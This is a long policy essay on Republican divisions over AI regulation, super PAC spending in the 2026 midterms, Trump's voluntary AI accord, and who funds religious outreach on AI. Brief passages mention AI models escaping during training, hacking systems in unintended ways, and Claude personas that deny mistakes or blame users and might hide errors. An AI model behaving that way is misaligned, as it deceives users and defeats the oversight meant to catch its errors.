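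A secular Republican could accept most of his case. Trump won with the votes of people who wanted secure jobs and stable families. If AI takes entry-level jobs and draws teenagers away from their families, those people are hurt while investors profit. When a state tries to help, the investors' friends in the White House try to stop it. Eventually the voters will notice and leave the party, and the investors will make friends with whoever wins.

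Bannon told Mitchell that this had already begun, because young Americans worried about losing jobs to AI were turning against Trump. Trump's approval among young Americans had fallen steeply, but they could have been unhappy about prices or other things.

Sacks and Andreessen argue that American companies need capital, electricity and predictable rules to win the race with China. Sacks wrote in May 2026 that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. He blamed state legislatures as well as "woke" politicians in Washington.

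The argument for a single federal AI law instead of separate state laws should appeal to conservatives in particular. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. A company can't easily train a separate model for each state, so a strict law in California or New York may end up governing people in Texas, who didn't elect the legislators who wrote it. A federal law would at least come from legislators Texans helped elect.

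This is a good argument for a national law, but the investors' allies first tried to block state laws without replacing them. Their economic figures also call for caution. The CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate relies on the group's own assumptions.

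### The ten-year bar in Congress

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the Senate push for the 2025 budget bill's ten-year bar on state AI rules, and tied the bar to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with him. She abandoned the deal within about a day and sponsored an amendment to remove the bar. Josh Hawley had also opposed the bar. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

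The margin makes Republicans look more united than they were. Cruz voted to remove the provision once he had lost, and other senators had no reason to defend it when it was certain to fail. Still, Blackburn and Hawley had beaten the investors and Cruz, who chaired the committee responsible for technology.

The investors' allies tried again that autumn. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republicans were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. Supporters wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Members of both parties objected, and congressional leaders left it out.

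### The December 2025 order

After failing twice in Congress, supporters of preemption turned to the president. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denied states with "onerous" AI laws some of the money left over from a federal broadband programme. Trump asked Sacks and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety. Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida criticised the order.

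Within days of the signing, Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, pointed out that a president can't repeal a state law. The federal government can still make one expensive to defend. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 AI Act in Colorado, which is run by Democrats, and that Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The new law mainly requires companies to notify people. Polis had doubted the original law from the start, so the lawsuits may only have hurried him.

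Federal officials continued to challenge state AI laws in 2026. In March the White House published a framework for legislation that would protect children and override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that federal regulation overrides a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. Neither document has the force of a statute.

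### Utah, Florida and Texas

The clearest clash between the White House and a Republican state was in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator who used to work at Google, wrote a bill covering companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, a threshold only the largest developers reach. The bill would have required the biggest of these companies to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If their chatbots were popular and minors were likely to use them, they would also have had to publish a child protection plan. Employees could have sued if their company punished them for exposing problems.

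A state House committee passed the bill without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. In June, Fiefia, the bill's author, beat Dan McCay, a sitting Republican state senator, in a primary with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

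DeSantis proposed an "AI bill of rights" for Florida a week before Trump signed the December order. As a governor with his own following, he could oppose Trump more openly than Utah's senators could. But he needed the legislature to pass the proposal, and its Republican members had to choose between him and the president.

Texas legislators settled for narrow laws. Mitchell reports that one protects minors from online content that glorifies suicide and self-harm, and another bans AI systems made to produce child pornography and other sexual deepfakes. Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican behind the main Texas bill, first proposed much broader rules on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, but cut them back after businesses objected.

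Companies can accept laws like these because they cover harms that nobody defends. Fiefia's bill included child protection, but it would also have required the leading developers to report to a state government when something went wrong. This reporting requirement is much closer to what people who fear losing control of AI want.

### Bills in Congress

Hawley has sponsored some of the strictest AI bills of any Republican, including bills that would punish makers of dangerous chatbots and require federal testing of advanced models. He usually works with a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut. He has also proposed banning American investment in Chinese AI and trade with China in AI technology, which would limit American companies without making him seem lenient toward China.

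Blackburn's Trump America AI Act would give companies the single national rulebook they want in exchange for protections for "children, creators, conservatives, and communities". She told Mitchell that Trump had asked her to introduce it, and that technology companies contacted her "every single day" to object. Tim Estes, whose company sells internet safety for children, thought everyone in Trump's coalition except the technology donors could support it.

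The companies' objections suggest that a single rulebook won't win their support if it imposes serious obligations. Populists also have a reason to refuse the bargain, since they would give up existing state laws for federal protections that a later Congress could weaken.

In June 2026 Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a different compromise in the House, a draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would preempt state AI laws for three years. That month 203 state legislators, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze on such laws. Fiefia said in a later debate, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

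In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would apply to developers above the same threshold as Fiefia's Utah bill. It would stop states from imposing new duties on those developers to disclose risks, submit to outside audits or report incidents. Those were the main duties in the Utah bill. States could still protect minors.

After Democrats won the midterms, Trahan began rewriting the bill so that federal rules would set a minimum and states could keep stricter laws. Lau and colleagues report that her new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

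### The order that Trump postponed

In May 2026, Trump came close to requiring more of AI companies. A draft executive order would have given the government 90 days to examine the most advanced models before release. He postponed signing it, and less than two weeks later, on 2 June, he signed a milder version (O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The final order asks companies for 30 days of access, which they may refuse.

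According to PPC Land (2026), industry figures had objected to the draft, including Sacks, who had by then left his White House job. CGTN reports that his opposition surprised White House staff, who had thought he supported the order. As an outside adviser, he had apparently helped undo weeks of work by people in the government. Still, the investors didn't get everything they wanted, because Trump, who had cancelled Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, was now asking to see new models before the public did.

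### Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

The investors' main political organisation is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its opponents formed a rival network, Public First. Each network has one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats, so candidates of either party could get money from either side. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports the results with two races still undecided.

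| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | The AI company Anthropic, its co-founder Dario Amodei and other supporters of AI safety |
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
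| Elected | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is poor evidence of influence, because it mostly chose candidates in safe seats. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), which found that the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections by late October. They had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, before it became clear how unpopular the industry was.

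The largest of those primary contests was among Democrats in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

In November the investors lost their biggest contested race. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier.

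Democrats did well almost everywhere in the midterms, and a Republican's views on AI may have made little difference. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counts 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost as "AI boosters". That would suggest voters punished Republicans for siding with the AI industry only if boosters were less common among the Republicans who kept their seats. Republicans whom Public First supported also lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

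The evidence about data centres is better, since voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reported to its conservative readers that 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their choice. The pollsters asked about both together, so the poll doesn't show how many of these voters were thinking about their electricity bills.

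The money may have hurt support for safeguards among Republicans in another way. Rouhandeh reports that groups sceptical of AI spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. They had tactical reasons, since Republicans held power and many of the vulnerable seats. But a Republican senator who sees AI safety groups mostly attacking his colleagues may decide that safety is a Democratic cause.

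Both AI networks spent much less than some individual donors. Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the election. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in total, mainly to Republicans. Republican leaders therefore have reason to keep these men happy even if Leading the Future never wins another close race.

Some donors have begun to doubt the strategy. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation in September, and in October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left and says it will keep spending in 2028.

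### The White House in autumn 2026

When the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump refused. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The industry's money had helped to elect him, but some of these executives were now more cautious about AI than he was.

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Trump wants officials to say "super intelligence" for all AI, not only for systems that outperform people. Leaders of Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir attended the event but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

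Each company promised four things:

- controls to monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers;
- an internal team to check that the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of its board to oversee all of this.

The companies also promised to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Trump signed this commitment about loss of control even though he rejects guardrails. It also covers training, when a dangerous system might first escape.

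But nobody can enforce the accord in court. Each company hires its own auditor, and the auditor can't stop a release. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's four commitments don't mention children or jobs, the two concerns that populists and pro-family conservatives talk about most.

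The signatories did agree that turning these steps into law might make sense as AI develops. Republicans who want mandatory audits can now quote a document that Trump signed, which is probably more useful to them than any argument from a Democrat.

Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump said the Force would coordinate with religious groups as well as consumers and companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments*. This is a weaker role than the council seats Michael Toscano had proposed for religious Americans, because officials can consult religious groups without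 following their advice.

On 3 December the administration met the six companies to set dates. The companies agreed to hire auditors and form internal teams by the end of the year, and to adopt minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will "aim" to meet by that date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The dates make it possible to check whether the companies keep these commitments, but they face no penalty beyond embarrassment if they don't.

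### Why voters' worry has not become federal law

Majorities in both parties want more regulation of AI, yet by December 2026 Congress still had not passed a comprehensive law. Bannon would blame the donors. Their influence explains a good deal about the White House, where Trump cut a 90-day review to a voluntary 30 days after Sacks and others objected. It explains less about Congress, where the same donors lost a vote 99 to 1 in July 2025, lost again that autumn, and still don't have the national standard they have spent tens of millions of dollars to get. They are better at stopping rules than at getting them passed, because a bill fails if its opponents win at any stage.

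Officials more often cite rivalry with China as the reason for rejecting safeguards. If that were the main reason, the administration should have been strictest about the advanced chips that Chinese laboratories need. But in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

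Defenders argue that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That may be true, but a 90-day review of new models seems unlikely to help China more than 880,000 chips would. Republicans in Congress have been more consistent. In November 2026 Speaker Mike Johnson supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill, so many of them are probably sincerely concerned about the rivalry with China. The White House seems to give that rivalry less weight when a large American company wants to sell to China.

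Loyalty to Trump helps explain why Republicans who might support safeguards give way. Utah is the best example, because legislators there had shown no objection to Fiefia's bill in committee before the White House sent its letter. Industry lobbying may also have helped kill the bill. Blackburn evidently thought Trump's approval mattered, since she put his name on her bill. Loyalty had less effect in July 2025, perhaps because Trump had not yet made overriding state laws a personal cause. Fiefia's easy primary win suggests Republican voters will forgive a politician for defying the White House on AI, although a state primary depends on many other things.

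Republicans also disagree about regulation for reasons unrelated to donors or Trump. Newsweek rated every member of Congress and found that the average Republican and the average Democrat held similar views on AI safety and regulation. Many of the disputes among Republicans are about who should write the rules, so even those who worry equally about AI could oppose one another's bills. Fiefia wants Washington to deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and states to deal with children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Obernolte's bill would replace state rules for the largest developers with federal ones. Hawley trusts lawsuits more than agencies.

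This disagreement best explains why neither the investors nor their opponents have got a law through Congress. Donors and loyalty explain more about how the White House weakened or stopped particular safeguards, such as the 90-day review and the Utah bill.

The Democratic majorities that take over in January 2027 will change what Congress can pass, but Trump can veto its bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need eleven Republican senators and about thirty Republican representatives. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, already leads a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation with two Democrats. Republicans like him are more likely to defy Trump over chatbots that harm children than over limits on the most advanced models, which AI companies will fight hardest.

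## Who pays for outreach, and whether it is trusted

A pastor who wants to teach a congregation about AI needs money for speakers and study material, and someone who understands the technology. Few churches have either. Most people who understand it work for AI companies, which sell it, or for safety groups whose donors are largely secular, so a sceptical churchgoer has a reason to doubt both.

Critics on the right have publicized doubts about safety groups. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, claimed that public distrust of AI was manufactured, according to Fortune (2025). He cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a moratorium. She traces much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism, including Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. She may be right about the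 money, but a few donors can hardly explain why majorities in both parties want more regulation, since most of those voters have probably never heard of the groups.

Some conservatives also object to the donors' beliefs. *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), a Pirate Wires essay first published in Compact, says effective altruists give every sentient being the same moral claim on us and treat special love for one's own daughter as an evolutionary defect. Many effective altruists would call that a caricature, but someone who believes duty begins with family and neighbours may well wonder why people with such different values want to pay for his church's study group.

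### Humans First

The most public dispute over funding concerns Humans First. It began as a project of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that has warned of severe harm from AI. Joe Allen left Steve Bannon's podcast to help start it and worked alongside organisers from the left. More than fifty people came to a town hall in a Manhattan church in March 2026, and most seemed to be liberals, according to the newsletter Spitfire News. The organisers wanted politicians to pledge not to take money from 11 "Big AI" companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir. In Florida, meanwhile, the group was campaigning for Governor Ron DeSantis's AI bill, and Amy Kremer was recruiting conservatives.

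A month after the Manhattan meeting, Humans First announced that it was now a conservative group and that Kremer would lead it. Kremer is a Tea Party activist and Trump ally who helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the joint movement was a great idea in theory but could not have worked, because left and right operate in completely different ways and "our lexicon is different".

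Research on moral reframing gives some support to her point about language, but the two sides also wanted different things. Nearly everyone at the Manhattan meeting was worried about mass surveillance, while the Florida bill would probably have made adults prove their age to use a chatbot. In October 2026 the group published an "America First AI Policy" that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Its former partners on the left would probably have refused to campaign for the visa restrictions.

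The group's best-known work is a letter to President Trump in May 2026. More than 60 of his allies signed it, including Bannon, Michael Toscano, Geoffrey Miller and around three dozen church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. They asked for an executive order requiring the government to test and approve the most powerful models before companies deploy them. They compared these models to nuclear systems and aircraft because AI may soon help people design bioweapons or break into critical infrastructure. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Revolt as 60 Rebels Gang Up to Confront Trump* quotes their view that "no private corporation should have unilateral authority" to deploy technology that could deeply affect national security.

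The signatories also warned that companies might use dangerous systems themselves without ever releasing them, a more sophisticated worry than those in most religious statements. According to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*, even officials who favoured testing had backed away from letting the government approve models. The order Trump signed on 2 June made testing voluntary and did not include government approval.

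### The astroturf charge

In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Jordan Schachtel accused Humans First of being astroturf, a campaign that looks like a grassroots movement but is organised or paid for by others. He argued that effective altruists were using it because they needed a campaign that conservatives wouldn't connect with them. The Washington Examiner reported that Humans First's early funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that Moskovitz finances.

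Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years, and that Humans First was already separate from the centre when she joined. "We have not taken any money from him," she said. "I don't know who he is." The two accounts could both be true if Open Philanthropy paid for the centre's earlier work and the centre later used its staff and other funds to start Humans First. Kremer didn't say in that reply who has paid for the group since, though she said she was raising money.

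Schachtel is right that Humans First didn't start at the grassroots. But an organiser told Spitfire News about the group's link to the Center for AI Safety when asked, so the group wasn't keeping it secret. Its supporters also seem to have their own reasons for taking part. At the Manhattan meeting, a therapist described patients who take their problems to flattering chatbots, and an engineering student feared for entry-level jobs. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* quotes a New Jersey woman who helped organise a protest against a data centre after seeing a Facebook advertisement. She cared about the data centre and had only just learned who Kremer was.

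Schachtel also says that the group repackages old proposals for conservatives. That doesn't fit the visa restrictions, which the group seems to have added for its new audience, but it does fit the demand for testing, which safety groups have wanted for years. The letter's signatories included Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*.

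His claim that the real aim is censorship is harder to judge. The letter is mostly about weapons, infrastructure and finance, but it also mentions targeted disinformation, and many conservatives associate the word "disinformation" with officials policing opinion.

Critics have used large numbers to make the money look more sinister than it may be. The Bull Moose Project, an America First group, counted $5.9 billion from the effective altruism movement over six years. That total includes money for left-of-centre political causes and general charitable grants, so it does not show how much anyone spent on persuading conservatives about AI. The critics' side also has rich backers. Leading the Future, the AI investors' political network, started with about $100 million.

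### Grants and lessons for congregations

The Future of Life Institute has the largest known programme for religious groups. Its *Request for Proposals on religious projects* offered up to $1.5 million in total, in grants of $30,000 to $300,000. The institute has since described 16 winning projects without saying how much each received. If it kept to the $1.5 million limit, the average grant was at most about $94,000.

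The winners include groups from most major world religions. The Gospel Coalition will discuss AI in a podcast, at its women's conference and in training for ministry leaders. Wheaton College, an evangelical college in Illinois, will write a curriculum for pastors on the dangers of AI companions. Other grants will fund AI education for Reform rabbis, a declaration by Islamic scholars in the Middle East and North Africa, and work to help a network of about 350 churches from more than 120 countries agree on red lines for AI. Recipients may not use the money for lobbying or to support candidates.

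The institute asks every applicant to name moral red lines, meaning things AI developers must never do. It says each group should choose its own, but it also gives examples it likes, refers applicants to its own position on AI, and says the main aim is to avoid uncontrollable systems. A Baptist who thought the greatest danger was losing to China would have had little chance of a grant. This kind of selection is normal for a campaigning organisation, but it means the funded projects aren't a neutral sample of what believers think.

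The institute was also involved in several of the religious statements now cited as evidence of believers' concern. Future of Life Institute's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* lists its events since 2024. Johnnie Moore launched the evangelical letter to Trump at one of these events, where he shared a panel with the institute's president, Max Tegmark. Tegmark also belonged to the working group that wrote the September 2025 appeal to Pope Leo. An initiative supported by the institute coordinated the Salt Lake City meeting where the Latter-day Saint apostle Gerrit Gong spoke about AI that November. The same organisation has therefore been talking to evangelicals, Catholics and Latter-day Saints, which matters when their statements are cited as separate evidence of worry about superintelligence.

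This doesn't mean the institute bought their opinions. Kim, Moore and Gong have reputations to lose, and none of them needs a small grant. In 2023, three years before this money arrived, Collin Hansen and his colleagues at The Gospel Coalition already wanted to make AI a major focus, so in their case the grant probably paid for more of what they wanted to do anyway.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy group in California, has a smaller project. Its *Religious Voices and Responsible AI* describes a pilot with AI and Faith in evangelical churches in Southern California and in mosques around San Francisco and Seattle. The staff want to train pastors and imams, who would then teach their congregations about AI's dangers and benefits. The description includes no budget or measure of success. *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* (Vish and Khan, 2026) reports that the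 pilots had not started as of June 2026 and that the staff planned to publish a free curriculum in November.

Elizabeth Vish belongs to a church and Fatima Faisal Khan to a Muslim community, which should help them with their audiences. They noticed that teaching "digital sobriety", the encyclical's term for restraint in using technology, treats AI as a matter of personal choice, when much of the problem needs national and global policy. A congregation could complete a good course on healthy chatbot habits without hearing that people might lose control of AI.

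It is too early to know whether either programme works. The Future of Life Institute announced its grants in 2026 and expects early results within a year. Attendance figures alone won't show whether the programmes work, because people who come to a church session on AI are often worried about it already.

### AI companies and the clergy

AI companies can offer religious leaders a chance to speak to the people who build the models, which safety groups can't. Anthropic has done the most of this. Religion News Service's *Inside the unlikely Vatican-Anthropic relationship that's reshaping the AI ethics debate* (2026) traces its outreach to October 2025, when a colleague put the Catholic bioethicist Charles Camosy in touch with Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who was looking for Catholic voices. Brian Patrick Green of Santa Clara University and a priest, Brendan McGuire, visited the company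 that December. Longer meetings followed in 2026, first with about 15 Christian thinkers and then with Jews, Hindus, Sikhs and others.

The participants discussed how to make the chatbot Claude behave well, whether it might have moral status, and what work and warfare should be left to humans. Green said that Claude has "bad" personas, which may deny a mistake or blame the user for it. Some of the religious thinkers suggested giving Claude something like confession. Green argued that a model trained on internet text may not understand that forgiveness is possible. The proposal has a practical purpose, because a system that expects no forgiveness may have more reason to hide its errors.

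OpenAI, Anthropic and religious leaders met in New York in spring 2026 for the first Faith-AI Covenant roundtable, according to *Tech is turning increasingly to religion*, an Associated Press story carried by CP24 (2026). The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva body that works against extremism and human trafficking, organised the roundtable. It wants to agree on ethical principles through meetings in several countries, ending with a summit in Abu Dhabi (IBTimes UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable*). Companies have signed general principles since the Rome Call in 2020 without slowing down, so another set will matter only if it requires something they would be reluctant to do.

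Critics call these meetings "ethics washing", meaning that companies borrow religion's moral standing to improve their reputation. Green disagrees in Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, saying that Anthropic's interest seemed sincere and that religious thinkers would soon notice if it weren't. But he also recalls helping technology companies write ethics materials in 2018 that didn't always make a difference. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, doubts that outsiders should try to work out what executives really mean. She would look instead at what the companies do and at their business incentives.

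By Véliz's standard, the clergy have had some influence on how Claude behaves. Anthropic listed Green, McGuire and Bishop Paul Tighe of the Vatican's culture department among the outside commenters on Claude's constitution. There is no sign that the clergy have affected how fast Anthropic builds more powerful models. Green said one meeting left open the question of "what do we do with this information".

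Anthropic has gained more visibly. In March 2026 Camosy led a group of Catholic scholars who filed a court brief supporting the company in its dispute with the US Defense Department. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The scholars had good Catholic reasons to support that refusal, and might have done so without meeting anyone from the company. But some of them had met people from Anthropic, which makes the brief easier for critics to dismiss.

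### Anthropic at the Vatican

The same argument arose over Olah's place on the panel that presented *Magnifica Humanitas* in May 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some critics thought the Vatican was giving Anthropic a seal of approval. Camosy thought instead that Olah's presence would give the pope's document credibility in Silicon Valley. Olah studies what happens inside AI models, and Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, feared that his presence would lead people to conclude that superintelligence is acceptable as long as someone can read its thoughts.

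Days later Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and on 1 June it filed confidentially to go public. The Indian Express' *Did Pope Leo’s AI encyclical give Anthropic a legitimacy boost* asks whether the Vatican helped. The encyclical probably made little difference to the funding round, since a round that large takes more than a week to negotiate. It may have done more for the company's reputation, which is harder to measure.

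The New York Times later reported that Anthropic had privately tried to influence the Vatican. Letters from Leo's *NYT*, a Catholic newsletter's summary of the report, says that Olah read the encyclical a few days early, objected to its treatment of AI consciousness and suggested that Anthropic pull out of the presentation. Two participants said that he and his team then pressed the pope's advisers to seriously consider whether machines could be conscious. The Times also described months of meetings with religious scholars, many under nondisclosure agreements, and a dinner at an expensive San Francisco restaurant. Anthropic would not discuss details of its conversations with the Vatican, according to The News International's *Could AI be conscious?*.

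If the report is accurate, it weakens the simplest version of the charge about moral cover, because a company that wanted only the publicity of appearing with the pope would not have considered leaving over a paragraph of philosophy. But sincere people can lobby for a view that suits their employer. The newsletter points out that if an AI system were conscious, people might blame it for a wrongful killing instead of the company or army that used it.

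The lobbying failed, and Leo kept the passage saying that AI systems have no experiences or moral conscience. Camosy, who left his talks with Anthropic with "more questions than answers", eventually decided that Claude is not conscious. So the clergy held to their own judgement, at least in the cases that became public. The secrecy may do more harm than the lobbying did. Many bishops received no advance copy of the encyclical, according to National Catholic Register's *Inside the Launch of ‘Magnifica Humanitas’*, and they may be unhappy to learn that an AI company read it first.

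### Gloo

Gloo, a Nasdaq-listed Colorado company, has a more ordinary commercial interest, because it sells software and AI tools to churches and large religious charities. It has also written a benchmark that scores AI models on how well they contribute to human well-being. Steele Billings, its president of AI, says in Christian Daily International's *Abundance or dystopia?* that Christians are "called to shape" the technology. He may well believe this, but churches that take his advice are also more likely to need Gloo's products.

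Gloo also partnered with Barna on its survey of Christians and pastors. Most of the pastors called AI a threat, so the survey doesn't read like an advertisement. A sponsor's interest is more likely to affect which questions a pollster asks. Barna's published results are mostly about whether Christians trust AI with Scripture and spiritual growth, which a company designing church software would want to know. They don't cover whether Christians want powerful models slowed down or tested.

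### What disclosure and independence could fix

Humans First could answer much of the astroturf charge by publishing a list of its donors, including whatever the Center for AI Safety spent on starting it. The group asks politicians to refuse money from AI companies, so people can fairly ask about its own funding. Disclosure would let a pastor who signed the letter tell his congregation who funds the group, though it wouldn't satisfy Schachtel, who dislikes the policy as well as the funding.

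The Future of Life Institute could publish the size of each grant, and recipients could name the funder on the study guides and podcasts it pays for. Religious leaders who sign an open letter could also say who drafted it. Some listeners will trust the message less once they know who funded or drafted it, but they would trust it even less if they found out from a hostile journalist.

Nondisclosure agreements make sense for a company's trade secrets, but not for what it asks of the clergy. Anthropic and OpenAI could publish the advice they receive from religious leaders and say which parts they rejected. Theologians could pay for their own dinners and mention their contacts with the companies whenever they give advice elsewhere. Camosy is a consultant to the US bishops' AI task force, and Green belongs to a Vatican working group on AI and publicly supported the executives' call for a slowdown.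 Both have told reporters about meeting Anthropic, but a parishioner who reads their advice in a Catholic newspaper may not know about those meetings.

To be independent, churches would have to pay for more of this outreach themselves. The Future of Life Institute's whole grant programme cost at most $1.5 million, which a few large denominations could raise together. Catholic and evangelical universities already employ computer scientists who could check what the companies and the safety groups tell them. Churches would then be free to reach conclusions that neither kind of funder likes, such as opposing AI companions while supporting faster work on medical AI.
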